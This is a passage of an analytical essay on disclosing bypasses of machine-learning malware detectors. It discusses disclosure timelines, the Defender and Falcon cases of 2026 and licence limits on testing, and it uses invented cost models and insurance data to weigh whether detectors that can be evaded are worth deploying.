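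Buyers could easily mistake EN 304 223 for a legal requirement because "EN" marks it as a European standard. Only a harmonised standard gives vendors a presumption of compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act, and cyberresilienceact.eu reported in July 2026 that no standard yet had this status. A vendor could follow EN 304 223 completely and still have to prove its compliance another way.

Voluntary standards may still affect how authorities apply the binding rules. The act requires an "appropriate" level of security without giving a number, so an examiner judging a malware detector will probably look at what the profession already recommends. A vendor that had ignored all of these documents would then have to explain why. Without waiting for regulators, buyers can write a particular standard, or an adversarial test with an agreed maximum evasion rate, into a purchase contract.

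## Who should be told about a weakness, and when

European law now sets deadlines for telling the authorities about attacks, but for most bypasses, who is told what is still a matter of custom. The finder may owe the vendor a warning, the vendor may owe one to its customers, and either may owe something to the public. Someone can meet one of these duties and neglect the others. In September 2026 a researcher published a flaw in CrowdStrike's Falcon. CrowdStrike told customers which setting to turn off, but put its full alert on a support site that only account holders can open, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researcher Shares CrowdStrike Privilege Escalation Zero Day*.

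The three audiences also need different information, so a finding can reach each of them at a different time and in different detail.

| Audience | Why tell them | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor | Only the vendor can change the product | The full method, with working examples |
| Customers | They can add other protection while they wait | Which products are affected, how badly, and what to do |
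| The public | Buyers can compare products, and other vendors can check their own | Enough to judge the product, seldom the method |

### Warn the vendor first

The argument for coordinated disclosure is that if the fix comes before the details are published, attackers who read them learn about a weakness that updated customers no longer have. Microsoft's *A shared responsibility* (2026) adds that the company works this way with hundreds of researchers a year, who receive payment and public credit.

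A vendor could abuse the arrangement by never fixing the flaw, so researchers usually set a deadline. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, reviewed 1,927 of its reports since February 2015. Vendors fixed 1,629 of the flaws within 90 days and another 238 within a 14-day extension. The team published the other 60, about 3%, with no fix available. These figures don't show how quickly the vendors would have acted without a deadline.

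Economic theory suggests that vendors would be slower to fix flaws without a disclosure deadline. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, model a vendor that bears only part of its customers' losses and therefore tends to release a fix later than would be best overall. A shorter deadline can bring the fix forward. For example, suppose a flaw costs customers $50,000 a week while it is secret and $200,000 a week once it is public. A vendor that bears a fifth of those losses would lose $10,000 a week before disclosure and $40,000 a week after it, which gives it a reason to release the fix before the deadline.

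| | Fix in 2 weeks | Fix in 10 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of developing the fix | $500,000 | $300,000 |
| Customers' losses if the flaw stays secret | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| Vendor's total cost | $520,000 | $400,000 |
| Customers' losses with publication after 4 weeks | $100,000 | $1,400,000 |
| Vendor's total cost with that deadline | $520,000 | $580,000 |

The quick fix is cheaper for everyone combined, but without a deadline the vendor saves $120,000 by taking ten weeks. A four-week deadline makes the quick fix cheaper for the vendor too, and the details stay secret until the fix is ready.

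Arora and colleagues assume that a vendor can always finish a fix sooner by spending more. But a bypass of a learned model may have no complete fix at any price, and a tight deadline might then only encourage the vendor to block the researcher's examples and declare the problem solved. They also consider customers who can protect themselves without a fix. Such customers are a reason to set an earlier deadline, but publication can then hurt those who can't protect themselves. For example, a bank could add a second scanner within a day, but a dental practice might not see the notice.

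### Publish at once

Customers are at risk from the day a flaw exists, whether or not anyone has told them. If attackers already know about it, secrecy mainly protects the vendor's reputation. Customers who are told can immediately restrict what runs on their important servers, and their anger gives the vendor a strong reason to fix the flaw quickly.

Supporters of immediate publication can also point to researchers who reported flaws privately and regretted it. In 2024, Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative complained that it had reported a flaw attackers were already using, and that Microsoft had patched it without acknowledging the report. A Check Point researcher said Microsoft had fixed his bug without telling him, according to The Record's *Microsoft calls zero-day releases ‘never justifiable’ as researcher threatens to drop more*.

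In November 2026 two organisations that find many flaws moved partly towards this position. Project Zero had been giving vendors 90 days to produce a fix and customers another 30 to install it. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) reports that the team has dropped the extra 30 days and will cut the deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Anthropic, an AI company that uses its models to look for flaws in other people's software, will allow 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, according to its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026).

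Both organisations' main reason was that AI has made it more likely that somebody else will find the same flaw during the waiting period. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, adds that attackers can now use AI to work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so withholding the details for a month after the patch achieves little. Anthropic still plans to wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*.

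Details of a flaw can also leak before the agreed disclosure date. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes this happening to two serious flaws, in PHP and Java, within about a month of each other.

There is also good evidence against disclosing flaws straight to the public. In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), Mitra and Ransbotham compared attacks on flaws disclosed this way with attacks on flaws disclosed through more limited channels. Immediate public disclosure made attacks start sooner, spread them to more targets and raised the risk of a first attack, though it did not change the total number of attacks. The effect was larger when researchers were reporting many flaws at once. That could matter now, because 2026 had brought 100,000 new vulnerabilities by November, more than double the total for 2025, according to ITPro's *Companies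 will be given 30-day patch deadlines*.

More recent figures from CrowdStrike suggest that attackers act quickly once someone publishes working attack code. Of the exploited flaws it observed that had public attack code, attackers used 91% within 48 hours and the fastest within 35 minutes (Cerrudo, 2026, *Hackers Exploit Flaws Within 35 Minutes, CrowdStrike Finds*). These figures cover only flaws that attackers exploited, so they cannot show how often publication leads to an attack.

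None of this evidence applies directly to detectors. Mitra and Ransbotham used records of attacks that security systems had recognised, and attacks using a published bypass might increase tenfold without appearing in such data.

### Keep it quiet

Some people would tell only the vendor about a bypass. A detector has many possible bypasses, so closing one may protect customers only a little, while a published explanation could teach attackers how to find others. A vendor that stays silent can also add a rule that recognises the technique and watch who tries it. Publication would make this less useful, because the more capable attackers would probably stop using the technique.

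Keeping a bypass confidential makes most sense when it is hard to find, attackers do not seem to be using it, and the vendor cannot fully repair it. Confidentiality becomes harder to defend as others become more likely to find the bypass independently. It also leaves customers unable to judge how much they depend on the detector and removes pressure on a slow vendor to act.

Secrecy need not be complete, however. The Google researchers who repaired Gmail's file-type model published the attack and the design of the defence, so readers learned what had gone wrong, but they withheld the secret key, which attackers needed most.

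### When the fault is in a learned model

Coordination over an ordinary software flaw can end once the vendor has fixed the code and customers have installed the new version, because the published details are then mostly harmless to them. *Securing AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expects fixes for machine learning to be slower and less complete, and more of the responsibility to fall on users because vendors cannot secure their systems. If a fix cuts a technique's evasion rate from 60% to 15%, for example, the published details are still useful to an attacker after the update.

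A patch to a neural network may reveal less than a patch to ordinary code. An attacker who compares two versions of a program can see which instructions changed, but two versions of a neural network may differ in millions of numbers, none of which obviously points to the bypass. The attacker could still scan a large collection of files with both versions and study those they classify differently. That takes more work, so a delay between the update and publication may be more useful for a model than Project Zero thinks it is for code.

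Another difference is that one technique may work on several vendors' products, as Kaspersky's experiments with substitute models suggest. A researcher who warns only one vendor leaves the others exposed when the details come out, but warning all of them makes a leak more likely. If each vendor independently has a 2% chance of leaking the details during the waiting period, the chance of at least one leak among 20 vendors is about 33%. It would be sensible to test the leading products first, warn the vendors whose products fail, and shorten the waiting period as the number of vendors grows.

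Customers also have trouble checking a repair. In July 2026, after Microsoft patched a flaw in Defender, the researcher who had found it studied the new version and claimed that it had problems too, according to TechSpot's *Microsoft's patch for a Windows Defender 0-day*. Microsoft had not commented, but other specialists could examine the same code. A customer who receives a retrained model sees only a new version number. To check the model, the customer would need the altered malware that used to get through, plus new variants, and a vendor has good reasons not to hand those out. An independent laboratory could keep the files, test both versions and publish how much of the malware each one missed.

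These differences make it more important to separate disclosing that a bypass exists from disclosing how it works. Project Zero began doing something similar for ordinary flaws in 2025. About a week after reporting a flaw, the team publishes the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, without technical details (Willis, 2025). A similar notice about a detector would warn customers not to rely on that layer alone, but it would also show attackers where to look.

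### Proposals for reporting flaws in AI

In *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems* (2021), Jim Dempsey and Andy Grotto recommended applying existing disclosure and vulnerability management practices to machine learning systems. They worried that too many organisations adopting these systems knew nothing about their weaknesses. A workshop the following July, described in CSET's *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, examined how far standard processes can deal with AI vulnerabilities, what stops people sharing accurate information about them, and the legal issues that attacks on AI raise.

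Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee go further in *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024), proposing a process for reporting *flaws*, which include security vulnerabilities and other kinds of harmful behaviour. Under their proposal, the developer documents what a model is for, outsiders can report behaviour that departs from it, and an independent panel settles disputes. For detectors, this would avoid much of the argument over whether a bypass is a vulnerability. A vendor that documented its product as resistant to altered malware would have to accept a report of altered malware evading it. But a vendor could write a vague description and then reject most reports. Cattell acknowledges in AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration* that the paper leaves out the drawbacks of the process, mostly because nobody had tested it.

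*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, by 34 specialists, calls for legal protection for researchers and a better system for passing on their reports, according to Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward schemes for finding flaws. The paper covers general-purpose AI, so it applies most directly to detectors built on language models. A shared reporting system would help most when the same attack technique works on many products.

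Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no established policy and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Security companies probably do better than average, since many of them report flaws in other people's products. But a vendor with a contact address may still not accept a bypass as something to fix. Spring and colleagues saw no clear line of communication between the academic researchers who study such flaws and the people who run the affected systems.

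### Was Skylight right not to warn Cylance?

Skylight announced its bypass in 2019 without warning the vendor, but left out the details needed to repeat it. It published those details seven weeks later, when the home edition was still vulnerable.

The announcement was a mistake by the standards of coordinated disclosure. BlackBerry corrected its cloud scoring as soon as it understood the problem, so a private warning would probably have protected many customers before attackers learned of the weakness. The later publication is easier to defend. The seven-week wait was shorter than the 90 days that were normal at the time, but longer than Anthropic now allows for a serious flaw.

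Someone who favours immediate publication would approve of the announcement but object to the missing details, because customers could not test their own copies without them. Someone who favours confidentiality would say Skylight was wrong both times. Attackers could learn from its first post that a simple, general technique existed, and CERT/CC doubted that any quick update would remove the underlying weakness.

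Skylight defended itself by saying it had found a bypass, not a vulnerability. This defence is weak, because customers face the same danger under either name. A private warning to the vendor with a deadline of about 30 days seems better than what Skylight did. The vendor would have had time to repair the product, and Skylight could still have told users of the home edition that their version remained exposed.

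### Microsoft Defender and CrowdStrike Falcon in 2026

From April 2026, a researcher using the name Nightmare Eclipse published a series of flaws in Microsoft products, with working attack code. Three of the first six were in Defender. All three were ordinary software flaws, not ways to make a machine learning model classify malware as harmless. Two let someone with a normal account take full control of the computer, and the third, UnDefend, let an attacker avoid detection by interfering with Defender's operation, according to Computer Weekly's *Microsoft hits out over irresponsible vulnerability disclosure*. UnDefend is the closest to an evasion in its effect, since it blocked the updates Defender uses to recognise new threats, according to HotHardware's *Rejected By Microsoft, 3 Defender Zero-Days Are Now Actively Exploited*.

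The security company Huntress saw attackers using these techniques from 10 April. Microsoft later confirmed in its notices that attackers had exploited all three flaws, as The Record reported. This is strong evidence that the published code helped attackers, though some might have found the flaws anyway. Microsoft credited two other researchers with finding one of the flaws, which suggests that Nightmare Eclipse was not the only person to find it.

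Microsoft said that nobody had shared the details with it before publication, and called the release of such code for unpatched flaws "never justifiable". Nightmare Eclipse accused the company of withholding payments, deleting an account used for reporting flaws and removing a credit. Reporters have not verified these claims. Kovacs (2026) later identified the researcher as a former Microsoft employee in *Nightmare Eclipse Drops New Microsoft Defender Exploit After Revealing Identity*.

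Microsoft's statement also said that its Digital Crimes Unit would pursue attackers and "those that enable their criminal activity". Some researchers took this as a threat. On 1 June Microsoft said it did not intend to take action against people for conducting or publishing security research, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Tries to Calm Legal Threat Fears After Zero-Day Disclosure Backlash*. Katie Moussouris, who designed Microsoft's first reward scheme for researchers, argued that threats from vendors lead researchers to tell nobody, which she considers far worse than publishing without warning.

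Part of the dispute was about wording. Microsoft dropped the phrase "responsible disclosure" in *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) to escape an endless argument, yet in 2026 it complained that the flaws "were not responsibly disclosed". In *MSRC; Tell The Whole Story Please*, Jericho (2026) objects that the older phrase implies that only the researcher can be irresponsible. The criticism is fair, but it does not make the attacks on Defender's users less harmful.

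The Falcon flaw, FalconFlank, appeared on 3 September. It let someone already on a computer gain full control of it by abusing a feature that removes malicious macros (small programs embedded in Office documents). CrowdStrike advised customers to turn the feature off while it investigated and said another setting still protected them. eSecurity Planet's *CrowdStrike Investigates FalconFlank Zero-Day as PoC Reaches SYSTEM* (2026) reported no confirmed attacks as of 7 September.

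CrowdStrike put its alert behind a login page, which did little to keep the basic facts private. *CrowdStrike Falcon zero-day privilege escalation*, a notice the University of Michigan posted on an open website for its IT staff, named the affected systems and the feature at fault. Once thousands of customers need to act on an alert, its contents are effectively public, so a vendor might as well publish the basic advice itself and restrict only the technical details.

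These cases are better evidence about disclosure than about detectors' models, because customers could eventually install a fix for the Defender flaws, which may not be possible for a model evasion. They also show that temporary advice can create new risks. One early suggestion was for users to turn Defender off, which would protect them from the flaw but remove Defender's protection against other threats.

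### When the licence forbids publishing a test

The licence terms of a legally bought detector can forbid a tester from naming it in a published comparison, as Fleshman and colleagues found. Such terms affect even researchers who have found no specific bypass and only want to report that one product is easier to evade than another.

In February 2017 CrowdStrike asked a federal court in Delaware to stop NSS Labs, an American testing company, from publishing a comparison that included its Falcon product. It argued that NSS had obtained Falcon through a reseller in breach of CrowdStrike's terms, and that the test was incomplete. The court refused, and NSS published a poor rating for Falcon.

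In 2018 NSS sued CrowdStrike, two other antivirus companies and an industry body, the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization, accusing them of conspiring to restrict independent testing, partly through licence terms. CrowdStrike and NSS settled in 2019. NSS withdrew its result for Falcon and acknowledged that the test was incomplete, the product had not been set up correctly and the results were inaccurate. NSS dropped the rest of its case later that year, so no court reached a final decision on whether vendors may use licence terms in this way.

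Both companies had a point. An inaccurate test can cost a vendor sales and mislead buyers, and CrowdStrike turned out to be right that this test was inaccurate. But a licence that requires the vendor's permission lets it block accurate tests as easily as inaccurate ones, and a vendor has most reason to refuse when it expects to do badly. A better rule would let testers publish if they described their method and settings and gave the vendor a week or two to point out errors. Large buyers could write this rule into their contracts.

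### What to tell customers

A notice about an ordinary software flaw follows a familiar pattern. CrowdStrike rated the severity of two earlier Falcon flaws, said whether it had seen any attacks, explained how to find affected computers and told customers to upgrade. A notice about a detector bypass needs more, because the upgrade may only partly work. An invented example might read like this:

| Item | Example |
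|---|---|
| Scope | Business and home editions, versions 8.0 to 8.4. Affects programs but not documents. |
| Evasion rate | After alteration, 130 of 400 malicious programs that version 8.4 had caught got through (33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 28–37%). |
| Attacker assumptions | The attacker can run the product and see its verdicts, but does not have the model. No specialist knowledge is needed. |
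| Known attacks | Two customers since 1 March. Others may have gone unnoticed. |
| Interim measures | Allow only approved programs on servers. Keep behaviour monitoring on. |
| Repair | In version 8.5 the rate is 28 of 400 (7%, interval 5–10%). An outside laboratory repeated the test with new variants. |
| Next update | 15 April, or sooner if the advice changes. |

The example leaves out which features the model weighs too heavily, what the attackers added to their files, and any sample an attacker could copy. It does reveal that programs are the weak point, which could save an attacker some time, but customers need to know this to choose the right precautions.

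The 7% figure should be based on new variants from testers who have studied version 8.5. If an interim measure turns off some protection, the notice should describe what customers lose so they can decide whether the measure is worth the loss.

"No known attacks" is also weaker reassurance here than in an ordinary notice, so the vendor should say when the weakness appeared and advise customers to rescan files received since then. If the repaired version flags a program that has been on a payroll server since February, the customer needs to investigate an intrusion.

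## Weighing undetected compromise against the protection gained

A customer who learns that a third of altered malware gets past a detector has to decide whether the detector is still worth running, and a vendor that finds the same weakness before release has to decide whether to delay the release. Both need to know how many intrusions the detector would prevent, how many it would miss, and how having it would change people's behavior. Nobody has measured all of this for a real product, so the worked example below uses invented numbers, mainly to show which ones the decision depends on.

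### A worked example

An organisation faces 100 attacks a year. A share *a* of them come from adaptive attackers, and the rest are ordinary. The detector catches 95% of ordinary attacks and 15% of adapted ones, so overall it catches

*D* = 0.95(1 − *a*) + 0.15*a* = 0.95 − 0.8*a*.

The organisation's other controls catch half of whatever the detector passes, and the rest become undetected compromises.

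Without the detector, 50 of 100 attacks a year succeed unseen. If one attack in ten is adapted to evade it, the detector catches 87 and misses 13, of which 6.5 succeed. Even if every attack were adapted, 42.5 would succeed, still fewer than 50. On these numbers, a detector that is easy to evade is worth having, provided nothing else changes.

Counting intrusions overstates the detector's benefit, though. Adapted attacks are 10% of the attempts but 65% of those that get through (8.5 of 13). If an adapted intrusion causes ten times the loss of an ordinary one, the detector cuts the number of intrusions by 87% but the total loss by only 53%. The example also ignores false alarms, and it assumes that the other controls catch adapted attacks as often as ordinary ones, which is optimistic if those controls include a second detector of the same kind.

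### When people rely on the detector

Now suppose that staff relax once they have the detector, and the other controls catch only 30% of what it passes.

| Share of attacks adapted | Compromises a year without the detector | With it | With it, if staff relax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 6.5 | 9.1 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 22.5 | 31.5 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 38.5 | 53.9 |

The detector does net harm when 0.7(0.05 + 0.8*a*) is greater than 0.5, which happens once *a* exceeds about 0.83. Even if the other controls caught nothing, the break-even share would be 0.56. Probably few companies face such a mix of attackers, but one targeted by a foreign intelligence service might.

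Research on driving and seat belts has examined the idea that safety measures make people take more risks. ISACA's *The Peltzman Effect and Cybersecurity* applies this idea to spam filters and antivirus software, but there are few measurements. For *The Case against Commercial Antivirus Software*, Jardine (2020) surveyed 1,072 people. Those with commercial antivirus software were significantly more likely to report a security incident in the past year, even after he corrected for the possibility that an incident had led them to buy it. People who saw careless email habits as riskier reported somewhat fewer incidents, but only if they did not have the software. The gap between users and non-users shrank by about seven percentage points with each year of use, and after five years the two groups were statistically indistinguishable.

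This fits the theory, but antivirus software also alerts its users to infections that other people never notice. Jardine tried to correct for differences in information, although a survey can only count incidents that respondents know about.

Pearman, Kumar and colleagues (*Risk Compensation in Home-User Computer Security Behavior*, 2016) monitored more than 200 Windows computers for over a year and surveyed 249 people. Antivirus users were more likely to have turned off system updates and to put off installing other updates, but neither difference was statistically significant. They were significantly more likely to have had viruses before, which may be why they installed the software. A few described the behaviour risk compensation theory predicts, including one who liked to "poke around on the Internet" and wanted something to clean up afterwards.

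Both studies concern home users, and neither measured whether companies cut back their other defences. The fall from 50% to 30% in the example is a guess.

### Is it worth waiting for a test?

Suppose three months of adversarial testing and repair would raise the detector's catch rate on adapted attacks from 15% to 60%. The vendor could release the detector now and never improve it, wait until the work is finished, or release it now and send the improved version as an update at month three. The table shows one customer's undetected compromises over 24 months, with the other controls back at 50%.

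| Share of attacks adapted | Release now, never improve | Wait three months | Release now, update at month three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 16.9 | 5.0 |
| 0.1 | 13.0 | 19.9 | 9.1 |
| 0.3 | 29.0 | 26.1 | 17.2 |
| 0.5 | 45.0 | 32.2 | 25.3 |

Waiting results in 12.5 compromises in the first three months, when the customer has no detector. Waiting is better than releasing now and never improving the detector only if *a* exceeds about 0.24. Releasing now and updating later is better than waiting at every value of *a*, because a weak detector is better than none for the first three months and the two plans are identical after that.

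This result is stronger when attackers adapt over time. If they need three months to study a new product, *a* starts at 0.1 and then jumps to 0.5. The customer then suffers 41 compromises if the detector never improves, 30 if the vendor waits, and 21 if the vendor releases and then updates.

The case for waiting must therefore depend on something missing from the table, most likely the risk that the vendor never runs the test once the product is selling. At *a* = 0.3, releasing first is still better if the vendor is more than 25% likely to run the test. At *a* = 0.5, the vendor must be more than 65% likely to do so. A buyer who doubts the vendor could ask for a contract that sets a date for the test and provides a refund if the vendor misses it. If the vendor refuses, the buyer has good reason to wait.

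Some products cannot be updated, such as a detector built into equipment that never goes online, so the customer keeps the version it first installs. The break-even share is still 0.24 over two years, but it falls to about 0.05 over ten years, because a three-month delay is small compared with a decade of using the weaker version.

People can suffer irreversible losses, such as a death or the publication of patients' records, during the wait for a release. At *a* = 0.1, the first three months bring 12.5 compromises without the detector and 1.6 with it. Such losses favour waiting only if an early release makes the worst intrusions more common, which could happen if staff rely on the detector and relax. Half of adapted attacks succeed without a detector, compared with about 60% (0.85 × 0.7) with a weak detector and relaxed staff. At *a* = 0.1, a year with the detector then brings about six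 adapted intrusions instead of five, but only three ordinary ones instead of 45. Waiting is better only if an adapted intrusion does more than 44 times as much harm as an ordinary one. At *a* = 0.5, five times as much harm is enough.

When *a* is small, reliance and irreversible loss are each a weak argument for waiting, but together they can be a strong one for an organisation that expects capable attackers and could not recover from a single successful attack.

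### The general formula

The Software Engineering Institute's *Measuring and Comparing Robustness of ML Algorithms Under Adversarial Attack* (2017) gives a general version of this calculation. Let *U*(*A*, *X*) be the usefulness of an algorithm *A* on ordinary inputs *X*, and *U*(*A*, *M*(*X*)) its usefulness after an attacker has applied a manipulation *M*. If the probability of manipulation is *q*, the expected usefulness is

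*E* = *q* *U*(*A*, *M*(*X*)) + (1 − *q*) *U*(*A*, *X*).

Replacing *q* with *a* and *U* with the share of attacks caught turns this into the formula for *D* above. The paper defines robustness as *U*(*A*, *M*(*X*)) divided by *U*(*A*, *X*). In the example, robustness is 0.16 for the untested detector and 0.63 for the improved one.

Hardening an algorithm has a benefit, the usefulness it gains on manipulated inputs, and a cost, the usefulness it loses on ordinary ones. It is worthwhile when

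benefit > ((1 − *q*) / *q*) × cost.

One line of the paper's derivation has a sign error, but the final condition is correct. In the example, the improved detector loses nothing on ordinary attacks, so hardening is worthwhile if any attackers adapt. If hardening lowered the catch rate on ordinary attacks from 95% to 93%, it would be worthwhile once about 4% of attacks were adapted.

The downsides of hardening counted here do not include delay. A customer that waits loses protection against every attack, ordinary or adapted, which is why the break-even share for waiting was 24%. People who argue that hardening has small downsides and people who argue that waiting has large ones can therefore both be right.

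The Software Engineering Institute notes that *q* may be unknown, in which case users should repeat the calculation over a range of values. This is the only option so far for AI detectors, because nobody has a reliable figure for how many attackers adapt.

### How long intruders go unnoticed

In practice, somebody usually finds an intruder eventually, whereas in the example an attack is either caught or never seen. Much of the damage depends on how long detection takes. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident response business, investigated in 2025. The median intruder went unnoticed for 14 days, up from 11 the year before. For espionage, and for North Koreans working inside companies as IT staff, the median was 122 days. Intrusions that used one backdoor, BRICKSTORM, lasted 393 days on average. Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days,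 so the victims could not establish how the intruder had got in. A victim that cannot prove what an intruder took may have to assume the worst and announce it.

| Who noticed first | All intrusions | Ransomware |
|---|---|---|
| The victim | 52% | 41% |
| An outsider, such as the police | 34% | 15% |
| The attacker, by telling the victim | 14% | 44% |

In nearly half of cases, then, the victim's own tools and staff were not the first to notice. A summary on longform.social, apparently based on the same report, gives a median of 25 days when an outsider noticed first and nine when the victim did.

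These figures cannot be used to calculate a miss rate. They exclude attacks that a detector stopped immediately, since nobody hires investigators for those, and intrusions that nobody has found. The true median is probably longer than the reported one because undiscovered intrusions are left out.

A long stay also doesn't prove that the intruder fooled a detector, because there may not have been one. According to Mandiant, intruders increasingly hide in network equipment and in hypervisors, the software that runs many virtual computers on one machine. Neither can usually run *endpoint detection and response* (EDR) software, which monitors individual computers and often uses machine learning. *M-Trends 2026* adds that network devices store so little data that investigators find few traces on them (Kutscher, 2026).

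A buyer with large gaps in its detector's coverage should probably close those before it worries about evasion. If 20 of the 100 attacks in the example arrive through equipment that the detector does not monitor, undetected compromises at *a* = 0.1 rise from 6.5 to 15.2 a year. Raising the catch rate on adapted attacks to 60% would prevent 1.8 of them, while extending the detector to the unmonitored equipment would prevent 8.7.

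Some attacks also finish too quickly for later discovery to help. Criminals who break in often pass their access to a second group, and Mandiant found that the median time to this handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Finding intruders within two weeks protects an organisation well against a patient spy, but hardly at all against a gang that can encrypt its files overnight.

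### Do companies with detectors suffer fewer breaches?

Insurers know which customers made claims and which security tools those customers reported on their application forms. Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* compares these records for American claims between November 2020 and November 2021. The insurance broker found that companies without advanced endpoint security, a forerunner of EDR, were 2.23 times as likely to have an incident as companies with it. The ratio for network intrusion detection was 1.67.

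If the first ratio were causal, endpoint security would prevent about 55% of incidents. The invented detector prevents 87% at *a* = 0.1, so the example may overstate how well detectors work. A rate of 55% would match *a* = 0.5, but gaps in coverage or a poor set-up would also lower the rate, so it isn't evidence that half of all attackers adapt.

The ratio may not reflect cause and effect, since companies that buy good detectors tend to be careful in other ways. Suppose a detector does nothing, and 900 of 1,000 careful companies own it, as do 300 of 1,000 careless ones. If 2% of the careful companies and 6% of the careless ones have a breach each year, whether or not they own the detector, then 3% of owners have a breach, compared with 5.5% of the other companies, a ratio of 1.8.

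Marsh McLennan considered each control separately, so its ratios are open to this problem. Requiring a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, for administrators' accounts scored 0.85, which, taken literally, means that the precaution makes incidents more likely. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (2024), a review of 18 studies, reports one study in which 69% of ransomware victims that used this precaution paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those that did not. The precaution does not help a victim recover its files, so the more likely explanation is that the victims using it were better prepared in general.

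Later data allow a slightly better comparison because all the companies own the tool. Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports that each additional 25% of computers with EDR was associated with a further 10% fall in the likelihood of a breach. At that rate, going from a quarter of computers to all of them would cut the likelihood by about 27%. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) reports that companies that let EDR block activity also had fewer breaches than those that used it only to raise alerts. Careful companies are still more likely to finish installing what they buy, so some confounding remains.

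Companies also buy protection after an attack, which makes protection look harmful. Gandal, Moore and colleagues, in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, studied 993 Israeli companies and first found that those with more precautions had more incidents. Companies that had fully followed government security guidance issued in 2017, well before the incidents in the survey, tended to have more precautions. When the researchers estimated the effect using only the differences in precautions linked to following the guidance, the result reversed. For large companies with high revenue that used online sales and cloud services, adopting six basic precautions, including malware detection, cut the chance of an incident within a year from 80% to 42%.

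This is the best evidence here that protection reduces incidents, but it does not separate the effect of detectors from that of other precautions. The method also assumes that following the guidance affected incidents only through the precautions counted in the survey. A company that follows a 140-page document may also be more vigilant in ways that surveys don't record. Failed attacks counted as incidents if staff had to deal with them, and only about a tenth of the companies with incidents reported any harm. The survey data also omit attacks that nobody noticed.

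### Reading the figures on Akira

Victims' records are easy to misread without a comparison group. At-Bay, an American insurer, reports in its *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026) that 60% of the companies hit by the Akira ransomware group in 2025 had a leading EDR product. This figure does not show that EDR is ineffective, because At-Bay does not say how many of its other customers had such a product.

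| Share of all customers with EDR | Risk without EDR, relative to risk with it |
|---|---|
| 40% | 0.4 |
| 60% | 1.0 |
| 80% | 2.7 |
| 91% | 6.7 |

If 60% of all customers had EDR, having it made no difference. If 91% had it, companies without it were nearly seven times as likely to become victims as those with it. The last row uses the adoption rate among the companies Marsh studied, according to Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025). At-Bay's customers are probably smaller and less likely to own a leading product, so the true ratio may well be lower.

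At-Bay also found that every Akira victim that escaped encryption had specialists monitoring its systems around the clock. This is plausible because two-thirds of the attacks came at night or at the weekend, and many reached encryption within hours or even minutes. Staff who read alerts only during working hours would often see them too late. But At-Bay sells such monitoring, and it does not say how many monitored companies Akira did encrypt. Its security adviser told Help Net Security, in *Ransomware, fraud, and lawsuits drive cyber insurance claims to new peaks*, that companies can get almost the same protection from an effective EDR tool. That is hard to reconcile with the 60% figure unless many victims had set up their EDR tools badly.

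None of At-Bay's ransomware claims in 2025 began with an email, which the insurer credits to better filtering. But attackers moved to other routes, and remote access services accounted for 87% of ransomware claims. Email still started 82% of financial fraud claims, which often involve a persuasive message with no malware in it. A detector's catch rate therefore overstates its benefit to the customer, because some of the attackers it stops will try another route.

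Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) credits AI-driven detection and better resilience for a steadier number of incidents in several countries in 2025. Many other things also changed that year, and claims at At-Bay, another insurer, became 7% more frequent.

The insurance data also provide weak evidence against reliance. Marsh McLennan warns against multiplying its ratios together because companies that have one control tend to have others. If buying a detector usually led companies to drop their other defences, companies with a detector would tend to have fewer other controls. The evidence is weak because a company can keep every control on its list and still pay less attention to each.

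### Who bears the loss

Whether a test is worth its price depends on whose losses one counts. Suppose each undetected compromise costs the vendor $500 in refunds and lost renewals, the buyer $20,000, and other people, such as the buyer's own customers, $30,000. Suppose also that the vendor has 500 customers like the one in the example, *a* is 0.1, and testing and updating the detector after release would cost $5 million. The testing and updates would prevent about 1,970 compromises over two years.

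| Who benefits | Loss avoided |
|---|---|
| Vendor | $1 million |
| Buyers | $39 million |
| Other people | $59 million |

The test is worth almost 20 times what it costs, but the vendor loses $4 million by running it. Buyers would gladly pay a higher price to cover the cost if they could tell which vendors had run the test, but they can't, as in the used-car problem.

Buyers also leave out losses that fall on others. A precaution that costs $40,000 for each compromise it prevents is worthwhile for everyone combined, but the buyer saves only $20,000 and will not pay for it. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* makes the same point about critical infrastructure, where private owners decide how much risk to accept and a much wider group, including the government, deals with the consequences. At-Bay's 2025 claims give some idea of the scale among companies. About 14% began with an attack on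 the insured company's supplier or customer, not a failure of its own security, and these claims averaged $145,000.

By contrast, RAND's *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses* (Romanosky, 2016) put the cost of a cyber incident at about 0.4% of a company's revenue, concluded that companies have little incentive to spend more on security, and suggested that they may already be spending the right amount. That would follow if companies bore the whole loss, but they do not. The average also hides how much small companies can lose relative to their revenue. At-Bay's ransomware claims from companies with revenue below $25 million averaged $422,000, which is over 4% of revenue for a company that earns $10 million.

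Lawsuits move some of the loss back to the buyer, but slowly and rarely. About 6% of At-Bay's ransomware claims from 2023 and 2024 led to a class action.

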